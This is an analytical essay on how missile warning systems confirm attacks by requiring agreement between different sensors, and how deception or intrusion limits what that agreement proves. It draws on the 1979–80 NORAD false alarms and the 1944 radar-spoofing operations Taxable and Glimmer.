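# Deceiving several sensors at once: automated confirmation rules in missile warning

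## How a missile warning is confirmed, and what deception changes

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and reports them to a government in time to act. The United States and Russia built theirs during the Cold War. China now operates infrared satellites and large radars as well, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take far less, so leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a report of an attack was true. A false warning could lead them to start a war while believing they were responding to an attack.

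The main safeguard is a corroboration rule, a fixed condition that a warning must meet before it counts as confirmed. In missile warning, the usual condition is that two sensors relying on different physical effects, such as a rocket's heat and a radar echo, report the same attack. The military calls this dual phenomenology. It works well against accidents because the two sensors seldom have matching faults. But an adversary who knows the rule could try to satisfy it, either by giving both sensors matching false evidence or by breaking into the network that carries their reports.

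### What each sensor contributes, and when

Infrared satellites supply the first evidence. They detect the heat of the rocket motor soon after launch, but only while the motor burns. The United States keeps six of them in geostationary orbit, where each stays above the same part of the Earth, according to Reuters' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024).

Satellites detect missiles by their heat, but sunlight reflected off cloud tops can swamp a missile's glow. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022), a lecture by a weapons specialist at MIT, describes how an older generation of American satellites dealt with this problem. The latest model of that generation carried more than 6,000 detectors, so each one covered a small patch of ground and took in little stray sunlight. Electronics on board discarded all but about 22,000 of the 34 million readings per second. Computers on the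 ground then subtracted the background, searched for flashes that lined up in space and time as a moving missile would, and compared the resulting track with those of known missiles. A satellite warning therefore depends on how closely a signal resembles that of a missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, noted that natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar signals. Operators can't simply reduce the sensitivity, because they would then risk missing a real launch.

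Next, radars send out radio pulses and pick up the echo from a solid object. The echo gives the object's position and speed, which together show where it will land. A radar can detect the object only after it rises above the radar's horizon. In the sequence that Hart and Goldwater set out, coastal radars detect submarine missiles within minutes of launch, and northern radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. When the northern radars were new, around 1960, they gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. With that much notice, radar confirmation would come near the halfway point of a 30-minute flight.

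Detonation sensors give the last and least ambiguous evidence. They are carried on GPS satellites and detect the flash, electromagnetic pulse and radiation of a nuclear explosion. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that a missile track does not by itself show that the warhead is nuclear, but an explosion with that signature at the end of the track does. The article describes the chance of a false alarm from these sensors as extremely low, though not zero. This evidence comes only after a weapon has exploded, a drawback Russia may accept. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes waiting for detonations on Russian territory as the standard procedure there.

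Sensor reports reach commanders through data links and processing centres, which produce no evidence of their own. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe an American system that brings the raw feeds together and analyses them for signs of attack. A computer, link or team that handles reports from several sensors is a shared point, and a fault or forgery there can affect all of those reports at once.

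Postol estimates that radars would give Russia's leadership 7 to 8 minutes of warning of a submarine attack. He allows one minute for the attacking missiles to rise into the radars' view, another for the radars to track and characterise them, and one to three for leaders to confer. Including the time to send orders and launch Russia's own missiles, his total is 7 to 13 minutes. On those figures, there may be no time to confer or to run an extra check.

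### Why a second kind of sensor, in numbers

Two sensors of the same kind can make the same mistake. A glint of sunlight might fool two infrared satellites, but a radar covering the same sky would get no echo from it. A piece of old rocket passing overhead does return a radar echo, but it has no burning motor for the satellites to detect. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. The American military instruction that Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* accordingly rates infrared and radar coverage separately. Sensor reports are independent when their errors have no common cause, so that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

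Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of two sensors falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the two chances multiply, and both sensors err on the same day once in a million days. Now suppose that a common cause, such as a faulty computer at a shared point, makes both err on one day in 100,000. That adds ten joint errors per million days, making a joint error about eleven times as likely. If an adversary also deceives both sensors on one day in 10,000, that adds a hundred more. Deception then accounts for about nine in ten joint false reports, and a better radar or satellite would hardly change the total.

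Accidental agreement should be rarer than one day in a million, because the two errors must also match. The radar has to show about the right number of objects, in the right place, the right number of minutes after the satellites reported the launch. A consistency check tests whether several readings fit one physical picture in this way. Accidental errors rarely pass it, but a competent deceiver would design the evidence to pass.

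In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the risk that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a real attack. They used fault trees, which combine the chances of separate failures, and Poisson processes, which treat events as arriving at random at some average rate. Random arrival describes accidental causes such as stray sunlight and failing chips reasonably well, but it describes deception poorly because a deceiver chooses when to act, presumably when leaders already half expect an attack.

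There is a more general reason to distrust the figure of one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens given a flaw, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. In missile warning, the argument depends on the two sensors erring independently, and deception is one way that assumption can fail.

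### The limit on what agreement can prove

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly two matching reports favour "attack" over "no attack". It is the probability of getting those reports if an attack is under way, divided by the probability of getting them if it is not. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the reports by this ratio gives the odds after them. If the sensors never miss a real attack and the only errors are the two independent ones in the example, the ratio is a million.

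Now let d be the probability that, on a day with no attack, an adversary is successfully faking all the sensors. The sensors then agree on a false attack with a probability of at least d. If an attack is real, they agree with a probability of at most 1. Therefore

P(all report an attack | attack) / P(all report an attack | no attack) ≤ 1/d.

With d at 1 in 10,000, agreement can never favour "attack" by more than 10,000 to 1, however many sensors there are. If accidents were the only worry, adding a third independent sensor that errs on one day in 1,000 would raise the ratio from a million to a billion. If the same adversary can fake the third sensor too, adding it raises the ratio only from about 9,900 to just under 10,000, a gain of one per cent.

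The effect on a decision depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose the odds of an attack on a quiet day are one in a million. Reports that favor an attack by a million to one would raise those odds to even. Reports that favor it by 10,000 to one would raise them only to one in a hundred, so a false alarm would still be far more likely than an attack, even with two sensors in perfect agreement. In a crisis the prior odds might be one in a thousand, and the same 10,000-to-one reports would make an attack ten times more likely than not. But the tension that makes an attack more likely may also make deception more likely. That would lower the limit on how strongly the reports can support an attack, at a time when commanders are most inclined to believe them.

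*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models the same effect in police line-ups. In the model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. A few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those each witness has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in 100 is biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50 per cent, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 per cent, however many witnesses agree. If only one in 10,000 is biased, the evidence is strongest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

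The reason for the decline is that honest witnesses sometimes fail to recognise a guilty man, so a long run of perfect agreement starts to look like a sign of bias. Sensors miss things as well. If each of ten sensors would detect a real attack nine times in ten, all ten would report it only about 35 per cent of the time, while an adversary in control of all ten could produce unanimity at will. The likelihood ratio would then be about 3,500, well below the ceiling of 10,000. (A careful adversary might leave one sensor silent for that very reason.)

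There are two ways to get past this ceiling. The first is to find evidence that the same adversary cannot fake. If only one in a hundred of the adversary's successes against two sensors would extend to a third, d falls to one in a million and the ceiling rises to a million. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about arguments, that adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are flawed. The second way depends on the fake being imperfect. Gunn and colleagues note that if a compromised test still gives slightly different results in the two cases, enough repetitions will eventually separate them. A missile in flight leaves little time for those repetitions.

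The argument's weak point is that nobody knows d. Engineers can count how often a radar errs, but the frequency of deception depends on what an adversary wants and is able to do. One day in 10,000 would mean a successful deception about every 27 years, which may well be far too high, but the conclusion also holds for smaller values. In the example, deception limits what agreement can prove as long as it is likelier than accidental agreement, which two good independent sensors reduce to about once in 2,700 years. Better sensors would make accidental agreement rarer still, so an even smaller chance of deception would be enough to set the limit.

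### Three routes to a false confirmation

An adversary can deceive a missile warning system through spoofing or intrusion. Spoofing means either staging a real object or launch so that sensors report an attack that isn't happening, or sending them false signals so that they report an object that isn't there. Intrusion means inserting or altering data in the computers or links behind the sensors.

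A real object can cause a false alarm even when the sensor works correctly, as a Norwegian research rocket did in 1995. On 25 January a Norwegian and American team launched the rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights, and Russian early-warning radars detected it. It climbed to 1,383 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, according to Postol's flight table. Russian press accounts collected by Russia Matters compare its path to that of an American Trident missile heading for a high-altitude explosion, which could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice seems not to have reached the radar operators. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the alarm apparently went all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless, though the details have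 never become public. President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm got that far. In either case, the radars had correctly detected a large rocket in flight, and people misjudged what it was.

Nobody meant to deceive Russia that day, but the case shows why dual phenomenology offers limited protection against a staged launch. A real rocket gives off heat and returns a radar echo, so both kinds of sensor would correctly report it without the deceiver having to fake either signal. The second sensor confirms that something is flying but provides much less information about what is on board or why it was launched. Checking the scale of an attack offers better protection, because imitating a mass attack would take a great many rockets. Podvig told Russia Matters that the Russian system is not designed to launch anything in response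 to a single missile.

The second sensor helps far more against false signals. The adversary has to imitate heat for the satellites and echoes for the radars, and success with one does little to solve the other. The two imitations also have to match in place and time. If the chances of success are low and independent, they multiply much as the chances of accidental errors do, and d stays small.

Intrusion can undo the advantage of requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree. Someone who can write data at a point that both sensors' reports pass through may be able to fake both reports with a single break-in, without producing any heat or radar echo. The reports are then no longer independent evidence, even though the sensors detect different physical signals. The rule's protection against intrusion therefore depends less on the sensors than on how separate their reports stay until they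 reach the people who compare them.

### Three aims of deception

An adversary might want to fake an attack, hide a real one, or make operators distrust the system. Faked attacks are the main subject here because corroboration rules exist to prevent false warnings. Few states would want to provoke a nuclear strike on themselves, but a third party that hoped to set two nuclear powers against each other would have a clearer motive to fake an attack. So might a state that wanted only to trigger an alert and watch how its opponent responded.

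Hiding an attack is in one respect easier than faking one, partly because of the corroboration rule. An adversary must deceive both sensors to fake a confirmation, but need only blind or discredit one to prevent it. The same trade-off exists without an adversary. A War on the Rocks article describes how the chance of reporting a real explosion falls when ground software requires several detonation sensors to agree before it issues a report. People who work on the system call this "the silent sensor syndrome". The article also describes a hypothetical case in which an adversary persuades American operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite, an explanation they would gladly accept because they think a surprise attack so improbable.

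Distrust takes longer to create. An enemy can contrive false alarms, and operators who have been embarrassed by several of them will hesitate to declare an emergency when a real warning comes. This can work even if the corroboration rule stops every false alarm, because each one still reduces operators' confidence in the sensor that raised it.

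## The American warning network and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980

US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, issued Strategic Instruction 534-16 in September 2011 to tell its operators how to handle reports of missile launches and nuclear explosions. In 2018 it released a redacted copy of the 111-page document to the Nautilus Institute, a research group. Hayes, the institute's director, analysed it in July 2026. A later instruction may have superseded it, and newer equipment may have replaced some of what it covers, but Hayes thinks the basic design is still relevant. The document shows where in the network people and computers compare reports from different sensors.

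### Detection, discrimination and notification

Strategic Command divides warning into three tasks. Detection means distinguishing a launch or a nuclear explosion from satellites already in orbit and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from the event's location and direction whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer or by voice. Each task produces some mistaken reports. Operators can adjust how many, but Strategic Command concedes that no setting will eliminate them.

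Discrimination only separates a missile heading for North America from one heading elsewhere, such as a test range. It does not test whether the missile is real, so a well-made fake would pass as one heading for North America. None of the three definitions mentions an adversary who imitates a launch, though the blacked-out passages may.

Operators account for dual phenomenology by rating infrared and radar coverage separately, according to how much of a threat area each can watch. Green means 75 per cent or more, red means less than 25 per cent, and yellow means anything in between. A single combined rating could be high even when the radars could detect nothing. However, two green ratings don't guarantee that both kinds of sensor watch the same places. If each covers exactly 75 per cent of an area and their gaps don't overlap, only half the area is covered by both. A missile from the other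 half would be in view of only one kind of sensor.

In theatre warning, which serves American forces abroad, the unit that first detects a launch then opens a conference call, reads out a set script giving the country of launch and the areas at risk, and polls the listeners. If someone doesn't answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard" and moves on. The Missile Warning Center joins the same call and decides whether the data are real or false. For an attack on North America, NORAD makes that judgement. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace. If the data lines fail, sensor crews read their data aloud over the telephone, a procedure called Voice Tell.

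Hayes was struck by how often the instruction requires information to be "unambiguous", which he considers unrealistic because information in a real crisis is usually degraded. Accidental errors also tend to be patchy and incomplete, so a competent deceiver's clean, complete picture of an attack would meet the requirement better than data from real sensors performing poorly.

### Why two satellites are one kind of evidence

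For theatre warning, Strategic Command gives a region its top rating only if it has stereo coverage, meaning two satellites can see all of it at once. Their two lines of sight cross at the missile and fix its position in three dimensions, which a single view can't do.

A second viewing angle also removes some errors. Sunlight glints off clouds only at certain angles, so a glint that dazzles one satellite will usually miss another. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that after a glint caused a false warning in 1983, the Soviet Union apparently launched a new set of satellites to view American missile fields from a second angle.

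Both satellites detect heat, so if something burns and climbs like a missile but isn't an attack, both will correctly report the same flame. Their data also go to the same ground station, where the same software compares them with records of past launches. The second satellite therefore helps rule out false signals from reflected light, but it offers little protection against a launch staged to look like an attack or data forged at the ground station.

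The network's designers dealt with a simpler version of this problem in its messages. Some reports travel by two routes, a fast one for everyday use and a slower one built to survive an attack, and a processor deletes the second copy so that one detection doesn't look like two. Theatre operators also have to cancel a "double release", in which one missile is reported under two track numbers. No filter can remove duplicates in this way when two satellites report, because their reports are separate observations, even though a single cause can make both misleading.

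### A faster standard for theatre warning

Missiles aimed at forces in a war zone may arrive within a few minutes, too soon for much checking. Theatre commanders have therefore adopted what the military calls "assured" warning. They want reports as fast as possible and accept that more will be false. "Assured" seems to refer to the warning's arrival rather than its accuracy. In strategic warning, which concerns nuclear attack on the United States and its allies, Strategic Command allows "little room for error". The difference makes sense because theatre warnings mainly tell people to take cover, so a false one wastes time and perhaps some trust, while a false strategic warning could start a nuclear war.

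The theatre and strategic warning systems share their infrared satellites and the Mission Control Station at Buckley in Colorado, which processes the satellites' data. The station sends theatre reports over one set of links and strategic reports over another. Ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan can also receive data directly from some of the satellites, so theatre commanders can get reports that bypass Colorado but still depend on the satellites. If bad data entered the Colorado station, theatre and strategic operators could receive matching reports of the same launch, and an officer who saw both might mistake them for independent evidence.

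Hayes worries that reports of an event in one region could reach the warning system, now centralised and global, within minutes. Dual phenomenology should stop a false theatre report from becoming a confirmed attack on North America, because the report provides no radar track of anything approaching the continent. The report could still affect how officers interpret the next ambiguous signal. In peacetime a theatre operator must take two actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. This saves a moment but removes a check against accidental release when a false report would do the most harm.

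### What a consistent deception would require

To deceive the satellites, someone would need the right kind of heat source in the right place. An ordinary fire or explosion would seldom match known missiles, though a real rocket might. The location is harder to arrange. Unless the signals themselves are false, a launch that appears to come from a Russian missile field has to come from that field, and only Russia can arrange that. Staging a mass attack is harder still, because the launches would also have to occur within a few minutes of each other.

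The radars then have to detect matching objects at the right times. Once a missile's engine stops, its path depends almost entirely on gravity, so a launch detected by satellite implies roughly where and when each radar should pick the missile up. The 2011 instruction lists radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California, among other places. For intercontinental missiles, the northern radars should report first, and another radar, PARCS, should detect the same missiles near the end of their flight. False echoes at one site would therefore have to match echoes at other sites thousands of kilometres away, as well as heat that the satellites recorded many minutes earlier. The deception also has to last, while every minute brings new readings that could contradict the old ones, and the deceiver gets no second attempt. Sustaining the deception is probably the hardest requirement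 for someone using false signals.

An intruder at a point that several sensors' data pass through can make the false data consistent, because a computer can generate every heat signal and radar track from the same imaginary missiles. Military testers routinely produce such data for exercises. Getting in is the hard part, and published warnings about hacking nuclear command systems focus on it.

A warning also has to fit what leaders know from other sources. The instruction defines "strategic warning" as notice, probably from intelligence, that hostilities may be imminent, arriving anywhere from minutes to days or longer beforehand. A mass attack on a calm day, with no sign that the enemy was preparing for war, would look very odd. One adversary could hardly fabricate all the diplomatic, military and intelligence signs of another country's preparations. But it wouldn't need to if it waited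 for a real crisis, so context protects leaders mainly in quiet times.

### Weapons that radar sees too late

All of this assumes that a radar detects the weapon while there is still time to act. Radar can detect a ballistic missile from far away because it climbs hundreds of kilometres, but a cruise missile flies low enough for the curve of the Earth to hide it until it is much closer. By the usual approximation for a radar's horizon, an antenna 25 metres up can first detect a missile flying at 100 metres when it is about 60 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile would reach the radar about four minutes later. Satellites may not provide earlier warning, because a cruise missile's engine gives off far less heat than a large rocket's. Hayes doubts that a system built around ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones.

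If commanders keep the two-sensor rule for such weapons, a real attack may land before anyone can confirm it. If they drop the second sensor, the evidence in the earlier example would favour an attack by only a thousand to one instead of a million to one, and an adversary would have only one sensor to fool. Commanders could also use a different second source, such as aircraft or intelligence, or wait for a detonation. "Assured" theatre warning already reflects such a choice, because the missiles arrive quickly. The choice would be much harder to defend if the response were nuclear.

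### How often the system raised an alarm

No one is publicly known to have tried to fake a missile attack on the United States. The closest thing to a test happened by accident in 1979 and 1980, when false data entered the American warning network downstream of the sensors, at or near the point where an intruder might have inserted it.

Officers at the time used three levels of conference call. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers of four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another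 147 about possible threats to North America. Officers held only four threat assessment conferences and had never held a missile attack conference.

Two of those four began with something the sensors had really detected. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, reported on both. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his superior that one of three radars on the west coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The object turned out to be an old rocket body falling out of orbit. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), written the following March, described the other case, which involved Soviet missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The area where one of them might land briefly included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In both cases officers had to work out what the object was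 and where it was going.

The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, concerned missiles that existed only in computer data. Similar equipment faults had happened before. NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, or about one day in 150. That rate is a poor basis for estimating how often a shared point might fail, because NORAD had kept no records before June 1980 and most of the errors were presumably too small to look like an attack.

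### Simulated missiles on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, testers at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain mistakenly ran a simulated attack on the live warning system instead of an offline backup. Smith's article from a Space Force base in Colorado, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, describes the test as a simulated third world war. The test used hundreds of artificial launch messages made to look as though they had come from both radars and satellites. The false attack therefore arrived with matching radar and satellite evidence, the two kinds that dual phenomenology requires.

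According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), early press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were misleading. Test software had somehow passed into the regular warning display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Four months later, in a letter the Archive has also published, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD's earlier request for a separate test computer had failed for lack of funds.

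The warning screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Forden writes that the false attack appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie, and that the displays showed a recognisable attack pattern. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the attack was convincing partly because it appeared in several places and so did not look like a local fault. But the screens agreed because they all showed the output of NORAD's computers, so additional screens would have added no evidence.

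The most detailed early account of what happened next is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers built around a memorandum from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, to President Carter. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had noticed that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. The satellites, their links and the radars were all working normally. The satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles, while NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way.

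Brown told Carter that the conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to assess that no attack was under way, and that the data ran for only three of those minutes. The first figure may mark the conference's conclusion and the second NORAD's formal assessment. If a missile had come from a nearby submarine, eight minutes could have used up most or all of the time leaders had.

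By then, at least ten fighters had taken off in response to the false warning. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president on board. Forden adds that land-based missile crews received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter shortly after the incident that no nuclear forces had done so. Brown had better information than later writers, but he also had more reason to be reassuring.

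### Random twos, June 1980

The next failure was in the equipment that NORAD used to send its conclusions to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD transmitted a constant stream of messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, explains that NORAD's own display received its data by a different route. NORAD therefore never saw the false numbers, and it could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

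The memorandum and the Department of Defense's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper, together show how little the displays agreed.

| Date in 1980 | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; later 2,020 | 200, twelve minutes after the first alarm | none | none |
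| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

On 28 May the numbers disappeared before anyone acted on them. On 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. The command's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, less than two minutes after the first alarm, because standing instructions called for this at any indication of attack. The display cleared and the crews shut down their engines, but a few minutes later the display showed new missiles.

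The Pentagon's duty officer convened a display conference only when false missiles appeared on the Pentagon's own screen. Soon afterwards a display showed that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed, but there had been no explosions. Hart and Goldwater were told that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things.

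It took much longer to end the alarm than to recognize that it was false. The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, apparently to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. That step automatically triggered further actions, and a Pacific command aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that no missiles were coming. The conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later.

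The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. A software patch meant to catch it did not work. Bomber crews started their engines again, although everyone involved knew that the system had generated false missile warnings three days earlier. This time NORAD formally assessed within four minutes that there was no attack, but Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 17 minutes.

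One of these alarms may have come close to reaching the president. The National Security Archive reprints an account by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, of a story told by Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive places this in November 1979 and Kimball in June 1980. June seems more likely, because the November alarm came shortly before nine in the morning, by Forden's account, while the June one came in the middle of the night and showed 200 missiles and then 2,020.

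Opinions differed on how dangerous the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO, Congress's auditor, told a committee in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are defensible. Crews started the engines of nuclear bombers because of a 46-cent chip, but no one prepared to order a nuclear strike.

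The remedies mostly gave people more ways to compare one source with another. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a new display that let NORAD see its outgoing messages, software that traced each message through the system, and line checks that no longer looked like blank attack warnings. The military also built a separate test facility for $16 million to keep simulations off the live computers. According to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the command centres kept a telephone line open to override false displays. Strategic Air Command's new corroboration rule required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

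### Would the same checks expose a deliberate fake?

Two of the three clues from June 1980 would be of little use against a competent intruder, who would choose plausible numbers for a false attack and try to send the same ones to every command post. The 1979 incident was roughly like this, since the test data had been written to resemble a real attack and several command posts displayed it. Officers still found the error within about a minute, because the sensors reported nothing.

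In a further memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published, Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the system would occasionally mislead and that human safeguards existed for this reason. The officers judged well, but they also had independent sensor readings to check. The papers by Odom and colleagues credit the direct lines from sensors to command posts, and in 1980 the readings appeared on the same boards as the false numbers. Without those readings, an officer in 1979 would have seen a coherent attack on the screen and had no good reason to reject it.

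The two incidents therefore support only a fairly narrow conclusion. In both cases the false data entered at NORAD, after the direct sensor lines had branched off, so it could not contaminate those lines. The satellites and coastal radars fed all four command posts directly, but the northern radars reported only to NORAD, and the other posts depended on NORAD for their data. False data inserted at a sensor site, or at a ground station serving every command post, could have reached both the processed display and the lines used to check it.

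On 5 March 1980 a computer at a coastal radar mistook a simulated target for a real one and reported it to NORAD, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). NORAD recognised the error immediately, but a general there was monitoring the radar's tests at the time, so people had good reason to suspect test data. The incident is weak evidence of how quickly they would have recognised false targets that arrived unannounced and in greater numbers.

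Silence is also only as good as the sensor that is silent. Let u be the probability that, during a real attack, the sensors would show nothing while still appearing to work. Then

P(sensors silent | attack) / P(sensors silent | no attack) ≥ u.

If u is one in 1,000, silence can reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of 1,000 at most. If the displays in a crisis had raised those odds to one in ten, silence from reliable sensors would lower them to one in 10,000, and officers could reasonably stand down. If u were one in ten, because an attacker might have blinded the sensors or cut their lines without anyone noticing, the odds would fall only to one in 100, and few leaders would find that reassuring. In 1979 and 1980 officers could see that the sensors were working normally. Someone faking an attack would also have to make officers doubt this, as would someone concealing a real one. Hart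 and Goldwater raised the related question of whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

An adversary who only wanted to provoke an alert might not need to deceive the sensors. In June 1980, crews twice started the engines of nuclear bombers because of false numbers on a few screens, though no satellite or radar data supported them. The Soviet Union could also have seen the bombers preparing to take off. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own and set off a chain reaction, an American defence official would give no assurance that they wouldn't. The National Security Archive recounts that the official only hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

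## Phantom fleets in 1944 and phantom aircraft in 1962

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were accidents. Deliberate attempts to make several sensors agree on something false are easier to find in other kinds of warning, and two left useful records. On the night of 5 June 1944, as the Allied invasion fleet crossed the Channel towards Normandy, British aircraft and small boats imitated two more fleets further up the French coast. In 1962 the CIA made a non-existent American aircraft appear on a Soviet radar in Cuba, and a Cuban pilot reported that he could see it. Both operations were spoofing; the deceivers listened to their opponents' messages but did not alter them.

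### A fleet made of foil

The larger operation, Taxable, headed for Cap d'Antifer, north of Le Havre. The other, Glimmer, headed for the coast near Boulogne, in the Pas-de-Calais. Robert Cockburn, who ran British research on radio countermeasures, designed both mainly to deceive Seetakt, the radar German crews used to watch for ships.

Seetakt sent out pulses three microseconds long, enough time for a radio wave to travel about 900 metres. Because each pulse had to travel out and back, two objects gave a single echo if their distances from the radar differed by less than about 450 metres. The beam was also a little over two miles wide at a range of ten miles, so the echoes of ships side by side within it merged as well. Cockburn had bombers drop bundles of metal foil close enough together to stay within both limits. The aircraft flew abreast, two miles apart, at three miles a minute, and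 each released 12 bundles a minute, or one every 400 metres. On the radar screen, their separate clouds of foil would appear as one very large echo.

The echo then had to move like a fleet. In Taxable, eight Lancasters flew long, narrow circuits in two rows of four, with eight miles between the rows. On each circuit an aircraft flew towards France for two and a half minutes and back for two minutes and ten seconds. The extra 20 seconds carried it one mile nearer the coast. A circuit took seven minutes, including the turns, so the foil advanced at about eight knots, a believable speed for a fleet. *Battle Summary 39*, the Admiralty's 1947 history of the landings, gives 12 knots for the faster American convoys and 5 for the slower ones.

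Small boats sailed beneath the foil. *Battle Summary 39* lists eight naval launches in Taxable and six in Glimmer, and four rescue launches joined them. They towed floats carrying balloons, each with a reflector inside that returned an echo like a large ship's. Some of the boats carried Moonshine, a device that answered the radar of a German patrol aircraft with false echoes. The crews also sent radio messages like those a fleet would exchange. About ten miles from the French coast, they anchored the balloons, laid a smokescreen and played recordings of large ships dropping anchor. Anyone comparing the radar echoes with the radio traffic or the sounds from the sea would have found that they agreed.

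The boats had to come close enough to cause alarm and leave before anyone could see how few they were. According to *Battle Summary 39*, Taxable's outermost boats were to reach the waters off Bruneval and Fécamp half an hour before first light, while Glimmer's made their feints at about the time of the real assault.

Cockburn rehearsed the method in May, first against captured German radars on the Scottish coast, where the operators knew what was coming. He then tried it on a British radar crew in Yorkshire who had not been told, and they reported a convoy far larger than any they had ever seen. TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told*, a magazine account from soon after the war, describes the scheme as having five parts. Besides the two fleets, some aircraft jammed German radar, others jammed the radio instructions to German night fighters, and others dropped dummy parachutists.

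### The sensors that still worked

Allied aircraft had attacked the German radar chain along the Channel for nearly three months. For every site they hit in the invasion area, they attacked at least two outside it so that the pattern would not reveal the landing place. By the Allied air commander's count, only 18 of the 92 stations normally active in the area transmitted that night. The Allies heard none between Le Havre and Barfleur, the stretch of coast facing the real fleet.

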